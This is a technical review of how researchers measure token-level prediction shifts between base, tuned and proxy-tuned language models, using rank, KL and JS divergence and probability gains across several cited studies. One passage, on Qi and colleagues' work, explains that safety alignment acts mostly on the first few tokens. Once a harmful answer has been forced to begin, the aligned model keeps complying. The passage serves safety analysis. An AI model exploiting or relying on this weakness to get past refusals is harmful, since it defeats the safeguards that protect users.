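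Full medical pretraining, which was meant to add knowledge, produced a share of only 5.61%. This seems to be a direct counterexample, but the training may not have added much knowledge. Zhang and colleagues trained four base models and do not say which one the shift figures describe. The pretraining raised Llama3-8B's score on CMB, a Chinese medical test, from 35.61% to 61.65%. It lowered Qwen3-1.7B's CMB score from 63.67% to 62.77% and barely changed its score on MedQA, an English medical test. The commonly shifted tokens include an end-of-turn marker used by Qwen models, which suggests that the figures come from a Qwen model, where the gains were small or absent.

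The comparison with ADEPT holds whichever of the four models was used. On all four, ADEPT scored higher than full pretraining on each of the three medical tests, and it shifted fewer than half as many tokens, so the training that taught more medicine had the smaller share of shifts. Many of ADEPT's shifts were at content words, including "diagnosis", "diabetes", "tumor" and "prescription", whereas the shifted words after full pretraining show no medical focus.

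ADEPT is meant to add medical knowledge without disturbing general ability, and most of MMLU is not about medicine. A small share on MMLU therefore mainly shows that the method left the model's other predictions alone, and is not a sign of learning. The share might be much higher on text about recently learned medical facts.

The results for GRPO are harder to reconcile with the argument. *The Imitation Game* reports average scores for three models in general reasoning, mathematics and programming. GRPO beat supervised fine-tuning in eight of the nine comparisons. Qwen3-4B solved 15.6% of problems from the AIME mathematics competition before training, 16.7% after supervised fine-tuning and 28.3% after GRPO. Qwen3-8B's responses averaged 1,330 tokens by the end of one GRPO run, and a share of 0.2% in a response of that length is fewer than three positions.

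The share is low for GRPO partly because it reinforces answers that the model has written itself. A token far down the model's list rarely appears in those answers, so training has few chances to promote it. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate solutions written by others, including tokens it would rarely choose. It also ran for about 1,500 steps, against 190 for GRPO, with a learning rate (which scales each weight update) five times as high. The two shares therefore reflect the source of the training text and the amount of training, as well as what the model learned.

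The three studies also interpret small shares differently. Lin and colleagues take them as evidence of superficial tuning, Zhang and colleagues take them as precise and economical injection of knowledge, and *The Imitation Game* describes them as targeted changes to reasoning. Each interpretation is based on which words shifted. In *The Imitation Game*, the words that shifted after GRPO include "count", "sum" and "operation". Those that shifted after supervised fine-tuning include "requested", "allowed" and "algorithm", which the study attributes partly to the surface style of the training data.

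Lin and colleagues also base their case on which words shifted and on the results with the fixed prompt. Both are better evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis than the 7.8% share. That share is more useful for estimating how often a guide would have to intervene during decoding if the base model is allowed to use its second and third choices.

A reference value would make the share of shifted tokens easier to interpret. Researchers could train one copy of a base model on chat responses and another on documents containing new facts, then score both on questions about those facts with the same template and cut-off. If the second copy learned the facts and still shifted only about 5% of tokens, a similarly small share after chat tuning would not be evidence that the tuning taught only style.

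## KL divergence at each position

KL divergence compares the two models' whole next-token distributions, while base rank gives only one token's position in the base model's ranking. KL divergence therefore also reflects changes in probability that don't change the ranking.

### The formulas

Call the tuned or guided model's distribution at a position T, and the base model's distribution after the same text B. The KL divergence of T from B is:

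KL(T‖B) = Σ T(v) × ln(T(v) / B(v))

The sum is over every token v in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token that tuning made less probable adds a negative term, but the total is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

KL(T‖B) multiplies each logarithm by T(v), so it is large when the tuned model often picks tokens that the base model almost never picks. KL(B‖T) swaps the two distributions and multiplies by B(v), so it is large when the tuned model almost never picks tokens that the base model often picks. Symmetric KL is the average of the two.

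Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares each model with a mixture of both, M(v) = ½T(v) + ½B(v):

JS = ½ KL(T‖M) + ½ KL(B‖M)

A token's probability in either model is at most twice its probability in M, so no logarithm in the sum exceeds ln 2. Unlike KL, which has no upper limit, JS therefore cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. It reaches this limit when no token has nonzero probability in both models.

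The table shows these measures for three invented changes. In the last two, the other tokens share the remaining probability in the same proportions as before.

| Change from base to tuned model | Top token | KL(T‖B) | KL(B‖T) | Symmetric KL | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tokens go from 0.41 and 0.40 to 0.40 and 0.41 | Changes | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.00006 |
| One token rises from 0.51 to 0.99 | Stays the same | 0.62 | 1.57 | 1.09 | 0.19 |
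| One token rises from 0.001 to 0.50 | Changes | 2.76 | 0.69 | 1.72 | 0.21 |

In the near-tie, the two terms almost cancel, so the KL divergence is 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.41) + 0.41 × ln(0.41/0.40), or about 0.0002. For the rise to 0.99, it is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.51) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.49), or about 0.62. Base rank reverses this order. By that measure, the near-tie is marginal, because the tuned model's top token was second in the base model's list, and the rise is unshifted.

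Both orderings can be useful. Under greedy decoding, the near-tie changes the chosen word and the rise does not. Under sampling, the near-tie makes almost no difference, but the rise cuts the chance of drawing any other token from 49% to 1%.

The last two rows show the effect of direction. KL(T‖B) is more than four times as large for the token that had almost no probability under B, whereas KL(B‖T) is larger for the token that left its alternatives with little probability under T. JS is nearly the same for both.

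Real models produce both kinds of disagreement between rank and KL. *LightReasoner* (2025) compares a stronger "expert" model with a weaker "amateur" on mathematical reasoning. Where their top tokens differed, KL(expert‖amateur) averaged 1.99, compared with 0.166 where they agreed. But KL exceeded 0.4 at 10% of the positions with matching top tokens, so comparing only the top tokens would have missed some sizeable differences.

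Divergence can locate a shift but can't classify it as stylistic or substantive, because none of these formulas accounts for what the tokens mean. If "edible" and "poisonous" exchange probabilities, the divergence is the same as if "However" and "But" exchange those probabilities. In Lin and colleagues' Superman example, the chat model slightly preferred "artists" to "writers", while the base model strongly preferred "writers". Their published probabilities imply a KL(T‖B) of at least 0.42 nats, although the choice between the two words changes the sentence only a little.

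### Truncated distributions

A full distribution contains tens of thousands of probabilities, so researchers often store only the largest. Many sampling programs also cut the list. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales those probabilities to add up to 1. Every other token gets a probability of zero.

KL(T‖B) is infinite if the tuned model's shortened list contains a token that the base model's list lacks, because the calculation then divides by zero. JS stays finite because M is above zero wherever either model's probability is. *Sparse but Critical* gives this as one reason for using JS, along with its symmetry and its upper limit, which prevents extreme positions from dominating an average.

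Even when the divergence is finite, top-p truncation can make a small difference between the models look large. Suppose the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.71 and 0.28, and the tuned model gives them 0.69 and 0.30. The JS divergence between the full distributions is only about 0.0002. With p = 0.7, the base model keeps only the first token, at a probability of 1, while the tuned model keeps both, at about 0.70 and 0.30. The JS divergence then rises to 0.12.

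*Sparse but Critical* calculates JS divergence from distributions truncated at p = 0.7 on its main test and treats values above 0.1 as high, so a truncation artefact could pass the cut-off. The researchers repeated the analysis with estimates of the full distributions and found the same overall pattern. Truncation therefore can't explain their main result, though it may affect the labels of individual positions.

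*Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* keeps only the tuned model's ten highest-scoring tokens and rescales the probabilities over those ten before calculating KL. This is meant to exclude common words such as "the", which the base model often favours and tuning suppresses.

That suits a study of factual knowledge, but it can remove a shift in style entirely. Suppose the base model gives "the" 0.60, "Paris" 0.36 and "Lyon" 0.04. The tuned model gives "Paris" 0.90 and "Lyon" 0.10, with "the" far down its list. KL(T‖B) is 0.92 nats. Once the analysis drops "the" and rescales, both models give "Paris" 0.90 and "Lyon" 0.10, and the KL is zero.

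### From positions to whole responses

*Sparse but Critical* proves that the KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole responses equals the expected sum of the KL values at each position, provided the responses are generated by the model named first in the formula. JS values do not add up in this simple way.

Small KL values at each position can add up to a large difference over a whole response. If KL(T‖B) averages 0.02 nats per token over 300-token responses sampled from the tuned model, the total is 6 nats, so a typical response is roughly e⁶ ≈ 400 times as probable under the tuned model as under the base model. Two models can be close at nearly every position when both are given the same prefix, yet be very unlikely to write the same text on their own.

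The rule also gives a reason to match the direction of KL to the model that wrote the text. On the tuned model's text, the sum of KL(T‖B) over positions equals, on average, the divergence between whole responses. The same holds for KL(B‖T) on the base model's text. *Features as Rewards* matches direction to text in this way. If a third model wrote the text, neither sum equals the divergence between whole responses. Ordinary JS values can't be added like this, because the corresponding rule for JS needs a mixture whose weights change with the probability of the preceding text under each model.

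### How many positions change

*Sparse but Critical* measured JS for two versions of Qwen2.5-32B trained by RLVR, one with DAPO and the other with SimpleRL, on the responses that each version wrote for AIME 2024. SimpleRL is more restrictive than DAPO, which allows a single update to raise a token's probability further than usual and has no penalty for moving away from the original model.

JS divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions after DAPO and more than 98% after SimpleRL, though the paper gives no threshold for "near zero" in this result. DAPO left most predictions nearly unchanged, yet accuracy rose from about 8% to 45%. With SimpleRL, which shifted predictions at fewer positions, accuracy reached only about 25%.

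The researchers also used supervised fine-tuning to train the same base model on 42,000 examples distilled from DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model. High JS values were more common and larger than after DAPO. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* finds the same contrast using KL. Tuning therefore does not always shift only a small number of positions. As in *The Imitation Game*, part of the difference probably comes from the source of the training text.

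A high share near zero also depends on how predictable the text is. Entropy measures this for a single distribution:

H = −Σ B(v) × ln B(v)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and 0.69 nats when two tokens have half each. Most positions with a JS divergence below 0.1 had low entropy, and the tokens at positions below 0.01 were mainly numerals, operators and other parts of mathematical expressions. Almost any competent model will predict "13" after "16 − 3 =", so agreement there is weak evidence of what training changed. For this reason alone, a response full of formulas can have a high share of unchanged positions.

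Among positions with a Jensen-Shannon divergence above 0.1, SimpleRL's shifts were mostly where the base model was uncertain. DAPO's shifts also included positions where the base model was confident, so DAPO training could overturn a strong preference for one token as well as decide between tokens with similar probabilities.

A common word can appear often at positions with high JS even if most of its occurrences have low JS, as was the case for "the". Suppose "the" occurs 1,000 times and 5% of those positions exceed the cut-off, while "Wait" occurs 40 times and 75% exceed it. A word cloud based on counts would show "the" larger than "Wait", with 50 occurrences against 30, although each occurrence of "Wait" is fifteen times as likely to exceed the cut-off.

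### What a rank rule misses

At positions with Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence above 0.1, the tuned model's top token was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. A rule that counts a token as shifted only if the base model ranks it below third would exclude all of these. In about 30% of cases, both models had the same top token, so even a rule that counts every change of top token would miss them.

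The base model usually gave the promoted tokens some probability already. It gave the tuned model's top token a probability below 0.01 at only about 5% of DAPO's high-divergence positions and at almost none of SimpleRL's. A cut-off of η > 3 misses most promotions of tokens that already had some probability, which helps explain why *The Imitation Game* found a very low share of shifted tokens after GRPO.

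A JS cut-off of 0.1 misses some changes in the greedy choice. If two tokens hold all the probability and swap shares, JS reaches 0.1 only when the shares are at least as uneven as about 72% and 28%. Swapping 60% and 40% changes the greedy choice but gives a JS of only 0.02. No single cut-off marks where a difference begins to matter, and *Sparse but Critical* uses values from 0.002 to 0.1 in its later experiments that swap tokens between models, depending on the models and the test.

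### Where shifts occur in a response

Lin and colleagues averaged KL at each position over 1,000 examples and found that it fell as responses went on, while the base model's probability for the chosen token rose to nearly 1 near the end. They take this as a sign that alignment matters most for early tokens. Some of the decline must come from the forced prefix, which grows with every position.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured the same decline on text that neither model had written. They used a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo to generate harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions, then calculated KL(T‖B) on those answers for the aligned and base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. For both pairs, KL was much higher at the first few tokens than later.

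This result depends on the choice of text. After several tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned model is continuing a response it would normally have refused to begin. Low KL at position 50 shows that the two models predict similar continuations once compliance has started, not that they would give similar answers to the instruction. Qi and colleagues suggest that training rarely covers this situation because people seldom write examples that begin harmfully and then refuse, and a model that has learned to refuse immediately seldom produces them during reinforcement learning.

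*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a mathematical reason for the decline. If a model tends to continue a text in the way it began, late positions contribute little to the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights. The derivation uses the derivative of each token's probability with respect to the model's scores. For the token's own score, the derivative is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Training therefore has little effect where earlier text has made the next token almost certain. The analysis covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

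Other kinds of training give different profiles. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to make reasoning models assess whether a request is harmful before they answer. KL(T‖B) stayed high throughout responses in their safety data and low throughout responses in their general data. They interpret the high KL in the safety data as deep alignment. It shows that the change persists, but a model that has learned to write out a safety assessment would have high KL over many tokens even if the assessment were poor.

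Reasoning models can also diverge again later in a response. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) used text from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and checked how often smaller models had a different top token. For 1.5-billion-parameter base and instruction-tuned models, the mismatch rate dropped to about 0.2, then rose to about 0.3. This is a rate of disagreement, so it can't be compared directly with a KL profile.

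The type of training is a more likely cause of the result than model size. Although the large model was over twenty times as big, a small reasoning model, also with 1.5 billion parameters, had a consistently low mismatch rate.

Much of the mismatch came at the start of sentences, where the large model wrote words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". Within a sentence, the mismatch rate fell from about 0.4 to 0.15 over the first several tokens. An ordinary comparison of an instruction-tuned model with its base showed no such drop. Li and colleagues call the mismatched words stylistic, but they conclude from the later rise that reasoning is less superficial than instruction-following. These claims are compatible only if a word can be stylistic in its local meaning and still matter for what follows.

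In *Sparse but Critical*, average JS divergence was highest near the start of the response, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end, where the trained model had learned how to format its answer and stop. After supervised fine-tuning, JS divergence was higher throughout the response and peaked at the start. Individual responses varied widely, and large shifts could occur anywhere.

How KL is averaged also affects the profile. Sun and colleagues state that their average at position k includes only responses with at least k tokens, so the set of responses changes as k increases. Suppose half the responses are 100-token refusals with a KL of 1.0 at every position, and the rest are 400-token answers with a KL of 0.2 at every position. The average is 0.6 through position 100 and 0.2 from position 101, although KL doesn't decline within any response.

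*Sparse but Critical* divides each token's position by the length of the response, so the average at each relative position includes every response. But the 10% mark is the 10th token of a 100-token response and the 400th token of a 4,000-token response, so this averaging can blur a peak confined to the first few tokens.

A pronounced average profile may also be a poor guide to individual positions. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by reinforcement learning. They let the base model write and substituted the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed, which happened at about 4% of positions. In 38 successful responses, the first fifth of the text contained 26.1% of the substitutions, slightly more than the 20% expected from an even spread.

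They also report that the base model's confidence helps identify the positions where training changed the distribution most. A predictor that uses only this confidence can therefore flag likely high-KL positions without running the trained model.

### Separating a token from its position

When divergence peaks early in a response, a ranking of words by average divergence is harder to interpret. "Sure" might rank high because the two models disagree about whether to comply, or because it appears at the start of responses, where most tokens have high divergence. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compares a reasoning model with a compressed copy by averaging KL for each token, without correcting for position. It finds that many of the highest-scoring tokens express hesitation or open a new line of reasoning. If such tokens tend to occur where KL is high in general,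 their averages partly reflect position.

Fu and colleagues separate them by splitting a token's average into two parts. Their comparison, described earlier, is between Qwen3-0.6B and an identical copy that also receives safety instructions. They calculate symmetric KL over the full vocabulary on 500 responses that the model wrote without the instructions. The method then has three steps:

1. Calculate m(k), the mean KL at position k across all responses.
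2. For each token, average m(k) over the positions where that token occurs. This is its position baseline.
3. Subtract the baseline from the token's own mean KL. The result is the token-specific remainder.

Suppose "Sure" always occurs at position 1, where the mean KL is 2.0, and its own mean is 3.0, so its remainder is 1.0. "However" occurs later, at positions where the mean KL is 0.1, and its own mean is 0.6, so its remainder is 0.5. "Sure" scores five times as high as "However" before the correction and twice as high after it.

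Fu and colleagues examined the ten tokens with the highest mean KL among those that occurred at least 15 times. These included openers such as "Sure", as well as "Title" and the double asterisk that marks bold text. For these tokens, the KL left after subtracting the position baseline was larger than the baseline itself, so their place at the start of responses can't explain most of their high scores.

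The correction is useful, but it understates the effect of any token that dominates its position, because the token contributes to its own baseline. If 90% of responses open with "Sure" at a KL of 3.0, and the rest open with something else at 0.5, the mean at position 1 is 2.75. Subtracting that mean leaves only 0.25 for "Sure", even though its KL is six times that of the other openings.

Choosing the ten highest means from many tokens, some with as few as 15 occurrences, also creates a bias in the other direction, because it favours tokens that scored high by chance. Calculating the remainders on a second set of responses would show how large this bias is.

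A baseline computed by distance from the start also ignores sentence boundaries. In the reasoning models that Li and colleagues studied, "Wait" at position 900 may open a sentence, where mismatch is common, while the mean at that position comes mostly from tokens in mid-sentence. A baseline for such text would need to include position within the sentence.

KL divergence compares the models' whole distributions at a position, and these are fixed before a token is sampled. If a model could begin its answer to a prompt with either "Sure" or "Here", the KL at the first position is the same whichever word it samples. A high average KL for "Sure" therefore shows that the word tends to occur where the models' distributions differ. Researchers need to compare the probability of "Sure" in each model to find out whether the models differ on that word.

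### Choosing a summary

To compare two kinds of training, researchers have to reduce thousands of KL values to a few numbers. The table shows three invented sets of 100 positions with the same mean KL.

| KL values | Mean | Median | Share above 0.1 | Share of total KL in the top two positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions at 3.0 and 98 at 0.001 | 0.061 | 0.001 | 2% | 98% |
| 20 positions at 0.3 and 80 at 0.001 | 0.061 | 0.001 | 20% | 10% |
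| 100 positions at 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0% | 2% |

A few drastic changes and many slight ones can give the same mean. The median separates the third set from the others but doesn't reflect the positions that changed most in the first two. In *Sparse but Critical*, the 95th and 99th percentiles of JS divergence grew faster during training than the lower percentiles, so a median would have missed much of the change.

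The share above a cut-off counts the changed positions but doesn't measure how far each one exceeds it. In one experiment, researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO and gave one a tighter limit on how much an update could raise a token's probability. That version had a smaller share of positions with appreciable JS but higher values at the upper percentiles, so which version changed more depends on the measure.

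A relative cut-off, such as the top 10% of positions by KL, can help researchers study where the largest changes occur. But it selects the same share of positions whether training changed the model a lot or hardly at all, so it can't measure the overall amount of change.

The share of total KL depends on both the number of shifts and their size. In *LightReasoner*, KL was below 0.1 at 60% of tokens and above 0.4 at 20%. If these figures and the earlier averages come from the same text, the models' top tokens differed at at least about 11% of positions, and those positions accounted for at least 60% of the total KL.

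Because KL has no upper limit, a single formatting token can distort this measure. The end-of-response marker is a likely example, since it was among the tokens that shifted most often in Lin and colleagues' study. If the base model gives the marker a probability of one in a billion and the tuned model gives it almost 1, that position adds 20.7 nats to the total, which raises the mean for a 300-token response by 0.07 nats. With JS, the same position can add at most 0.693 nats to the total.

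Choosing between counting shifts and totaling KL can also reverse a conclusion about style. In the earlier example, eight of the 12 shifted positions are stylistic if discourse markers count as style, so style makes up 67% of the shifts. But if KL is 0.6 nats at each stylistic position and 3.0 nats at each of the four content words, style accounts for only 4.8 of the 16.8 nats, or 29%. Publishing both shares, the direction of KL, and the values at the most extreme positions would let readers see whether the conclusion depends on a few tokens.

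## Probability gains in proxy-tuned models

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of proxy-tuning by how much the chosen token's probability rose and based their conclusion about reasoning, style and knowledge on those gains.

### From scores to guided probabilities

Before a language model outputs probabilities, it computes a score, or logit, for every token. Software then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, a step called softmax. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) derives proxy-tuning from an identity:

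tuned scores = base scores + (tuned scores − base scores)

If nobody has tuned the large model, the bracket is unknown. Proxy-tuning estimates it from a small pair, by subtracting the scores s⁻ of an untuned "anti-expert" from the scores s⁺ of a tuned "expert". If the large base model gives token v the score s(v), its guided score is:

s(v) + α × (s⁺(v) − s⁻(v))

The guidance strength α is 0 for the unguided base model and 1 in standard proxy-tuning. Write B, E and A for the next-token distributions of the large base model, the expert and the anti-expert. Applying softmax to the guided scores gives the guided distribution G:

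G(v) = B(v) × (E(v) / A(v))^α / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Guidance multiplies each token's base probability by the ratio of its tuned to untuned probability in the small model, with that ratio raised to the power α.

Suppose the base model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the logit difference between the small tuned and untuned models is +2 for the third token and 0 for the others.

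| α | First token | Second token | Third token | Change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.23 | −0.09 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.45 | +0.35 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.86 | +0.76 |

The third token overtakes the first when 0.1 × e^(2α) exceeds 0.6, at α ≈ 0.90. A count of changed top tokens therefore includes this position at α = 1 but not at α = 0.5, even though the three models are the same, so the count describes the guide's effect at only one value of α.

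Accuracy can be less sensitive to this setting. *RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula with a small expert trained by reinforcement learning. Accuracy on MATH-500 stayed fairly high for strengths between 0.3 and 1.5. Two analysts could thus choose settings with similar accuracy and report different numbers of shifts.

The guidance strength, α, can also change which words shift. Liu and colleagues varied α from 0.2 to 2.0 on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 often misleading questions. The share of truthful answers rose with α throughout, but the share of informative answers peaked at α = 0.4, perhaps because strong guidance makes the model decline to answer more often. If so, phrases such as "I cannot provide" would be less prominent among the shifts at α = 0.4 than at α = 1.

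### The published gains

For their token analysis, Liu and colleagues guided Llama-2-13B with the 7B chat model as expert and the untuned 7B model as anti-expert, at α = 1. At each position of the guided model's greedy response, they took its top token x and calculated the gain:

Δ = G(x) − B(x)

On GSM8K, they compared the left and right sides of the intermediate equations. In "16 − 3 = 13", the left side sets up the subtraction and the right side gives its result. The average Δ was 0.131 on the left and 0.056 on the right, a statistically significant difference. They concluded that guidance contributes more to formulating reasoning steps than to stating facts.

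On TruthfulQA, Liu and colleagues ranked word types by probability gain, keeping only those that occurred at least 100 times in the responses. The top ten were "Here", "Additionally", "There", "While", "several", "It", "provide", "respect", "common" and "personal". Typical contexts were "There is no scientific", "is a common myth" and "depending on several factors". These phrases are used to challenge a question's premise or add a qualification, and they class them as stylistic.

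They also counted how often guidance changed the top token, using the same three models on each test. The share was 13.5% on GSM8K, 17.3% on the open-ended instructions of AlpacaFarm, 18.0% on TruthfulQA and 24.6% on ToxiGen, where the model should refuse to continue a list of hateful statements.

### The ceiling on a gain

No probability can exceed 1, so Δ cannot exceed 1 − B(x). The table shows the same +2 offset applied to a single token at different base probabilities.

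| Base probability | Highest possible Δ | Guided probability | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.985 | 0.085 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.009 |

The small models push equally hard in every row, but Δ is over 40 times as large at 0.50 as at 0.99.

This matters for the equations because the base model can usually predict a result once the left side is in the text. Suppose its average probability for the chosen token is 0.80 on the left and 0.92 on the right. The average gain could then be at most 0.20 on the left and 0.08 on the right, and the published gains are 66% and 70% of those limits. With these invented figures, guidance achieved a slightly larger share of the possible gain on the right, which reverses the original comparison. The actual base probabilities would show how much of the difference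 between the published gains is explained by these limits.

Log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), have no such ceiling. The offset of +2 raises them by exactly 2 in every row of the table. A rise from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 1.65 to the log-odds, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.65 adds only 0.62, although its Δ is nearly four times as large. But log-odds can exaggerate changes that hardly affect the text, since a rise from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 2.3. Δ is better for judging the effect on sampled text, and log-odds are better for judging how strongly the guide favoured a token.

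Planning words can also be prominent in a list of large shifts because the base model is uncertain where they occur. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the predictions of Qwen3-0.6B-Base with those of the reasoning model Qwen3-8B on mathematics solutions written by the base model. Planning words made up 1.89% of all tokens, but 14.13% of the 1% with the greatest disagreement and 15.75% of the 1% where the base model had the highest entropy. The entropy ranking doesn't use the reasoning model, but the two rankings are not independent, because the disagreement measure was cross-entropy, which equals the base model's entropy plus KL(B‖T). Even so, an abundance of planning words among large shifts doesn't by itself show that tuning specifically affected them.

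Apart from the ceiling, treating the right side of an equation as a test of knowledge is a problem because a model can calculate "13" from "16 − 3", whereas the year a film came out has to be stored in its weights. A small gain on the right would show, at most, that guidance did little for elementary arithmetic.

### What the word list leaves out

With 817 questions, a word that occurs 100 times appears about once in every eight responses. If guidance corrected a different name in each of 50 answers, it would change 6% of the answers without adding any of those names to the list. The ten words can show which common words gained most, but rare content words may also have gained a lot.

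The filter is useful because averages over a few occurrences are noisy. In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) found that some of the tokens their method promoted were rare-token or dataset artefacts. Pooling all names into one class before averaging would reduce the noise without excluding names, and a baseline for how often each class occurs would help interpret the result.

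In an example from Liu and colleagues, guidance changes the claim being made. When asked who really caused the 9/11 attacks, the small untuned model favours a conspiracy theory and the chat model favours the truth. The offset therefore raises "extrem" and "terror", which begin truthful answers, relative to "Bush". However, such tokens are unlikely to recur 100 times across unrelated questions.

The test scores suggest that many answers changed in substance. Guidance raised Llama-2-13B's share of truthful answers from 56.9% to 90.5%, and its share of informative answers from 90.7% to 91.4%. Refusals alone can't explain the gain, because a refusal can avoid falsehood but gives no information. The base model may already have contained the true answers but assigned higher probability to popular misconceptions, in which case guidance changed its answers without adding knowledge.

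The TruthfulQA list also has the prompt problem that affected Lin and colleagues' comparison. Liu and colleagues gave only the chat expert a system prompt, which asked it to be "helpful, respectful and honest" and to explain when a question makes no sense. Such a prompt would encourage wording like "respect" and the phrases that challenge a premise. For GSM8K, the expert received chat markers but no system prompt, so the equation results avoid most of this problem.

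Five of the ten listed words open a sentence in their most common context, and guidance changed the top token most often at the earliest positions. Part of these words' gain may come from position, as with the high KL values for "Sure" in the previous section. But early shifts don't account for everything guidance does. Guiding only the first few tokens had limited success because the base model tended to fall into endless repetition afterwards.

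### Guides tuned for a task

The chat expert is a poor choice for testing whether guidance can transfer knowledge. Its offset is the difference between a tuned and an untuned model with the same pretraining, so whatever both predict equally well cancels out. This leaves only what tuning changed, and chat tuning is not mainly intended to teach facts. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which uses such differences to train a model rather than to guide decoding, describes the untuned model as a filter that removes capability it shares with the expert. In its experiments, differences created by training on a task transferred consistently, while those created by model size alone transferred weakly or unreliably.

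Liu and colleagues also tested experts tuned on trivia questions, mathematics problems and code, but their token analysis covers only the chat expert. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, except for the two programming tests, CodexEval and DS-1000, where it gives the chance that at least one of ten sampled programs works.

| Test | 7B expert alone | 13B alone | 13B guided | 70B alone | 70B guided |
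|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 55.8 | 36.8 | 55.9 | 45.2 | 62.7 |
| GSM8K | 40.6 | 6.6 | 43.9 | 9.6 | 53.9 |
| CodexEval | 68.9 | 33.7 | 65.7 | 62.0 | 70.7 |
| DS-1000 | 53.6 | 26.2 | 42.8 | 43.9 | 50.6 |

On TriviaQA, the guided 13B model scored almost the same as its expert, and the guided 70B model scored about seven points higher. Both used the same pair of small models, so the larger base model must account for the difference. This is consistent with the facts coming from the large model's pretraining. Some of each guided model's gain over its unguided base may still be stylistic. For a question about who was behind the Chipmunks, the base model outputs "Ross Bagdasarian Sr." and the guided model outputs "Ross Bagdasarian". A token comparison would record a shift after the surname, where the guided model stops instead of adding "Sr.", even though both answers give the same name.

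The difference between format and correctness is clearer with the mathematics expert. Its training solutions give the final answer after "####", and over 99.7% of the guided responses do the same. Yet only 43.9% of the guided 13B model's answers are correct. In the egg problem, it follows the format but multiplies the four muffin eggs by seven and answers 30 instead of 18. The chat-guided model answered this problem correctly.

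Under the Δ procedure, "####" would probably rank first for this expert. The base model would rarely produce it there, so its probability could rise by almost 1, and it appears in nearly all of the 1,319 responses, so it easily passes the filter. The list would then suggest a change of format, although accuracy rose by 37 points. Some of that rise may also come from format, because the grader takes the last number in a response as the answer, and a base model that keeps writing after a correct answer can lose credit.

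Programming tests score code by running it, so wording matters less. In the first CodexEval problem, the model must write a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a threshold. Llama-2-13B wrongly compares only neighbouring numbers and tests whether the largest difference is within the threshold. The guided model correctly compares every pair, using two nested loops. The loops use tokens such as "for", "in" and "range", which are among the most common in Python, so a list of frequent shifted tokens could make this change look like coding style.

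The guided 13B model did worse than the smaller code expert on both tests. The expert's learned coding ability therefore accounts for much of the improvement, and the larger model's general pretraining added nothing to it. This is hard to reconcile with a general claim that guidance transfers only style, although knowing how to write a program differs from knowing a fact.

### Guides for reasoning

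Cohen and colleagues studied a much weaker form of guidance, which adds the same offsets at every position for every question. They learned the offsets from the correct responses of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The offsets mostly promoted layout tokens, mathematical delimiters, solution openers, digits and a stop string, and accuracy on the MATH test rose from 30.30% to 33.14%. Since the offsets never vary, they can't indicate which theorem or value a particular problem needs. The gain shows that a general preference for certain tokens can improve correctness without supplying any missing fact.

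They also examined the tokens that the offsets made less likely, which Δ doesn't record. These included tokens associated with restating the question or turning the answer into a tutorial.

Proxy-tuning's offsets vary with the text, so they can do more than fixed offsets. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to guide Qwen2.5-32B. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the guide alone scored 28.9%, the large model 36.9% and the combination 41.8%. Words associated with backtracking, checking and trying alternatives were rare in the large model's responses but became common under guidance. Because the guide scored low on its own, it probably didn't supply the missing scientific knowledge. More plausibly, it changed how the large model worked through the problems.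 This evidence is indirect, since a model that is weaker overall can still know particular facts that a stronger one lacks.

In Ouyang and colleagues' study, token agreement was a poor indicator of accuracy. They took 50 solutions to MATH-500 problems written by a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, and measured how often other models predicted the same next token. The untuned 32B model did so at 95.22% of positions and the guided model at 96.37%, so guidance removed only about a quarter of the mismatches. With a 14B expert, the guided model reached 80.7% accuracy, compared with 68.6% for the untuned model and 81.3% for the trained one. If the agreement figures also come from the 14B expert, the same guidance closed 95% of the accuracy gap. The guided model may also have reached correct answers by routes that the trained model did not take.

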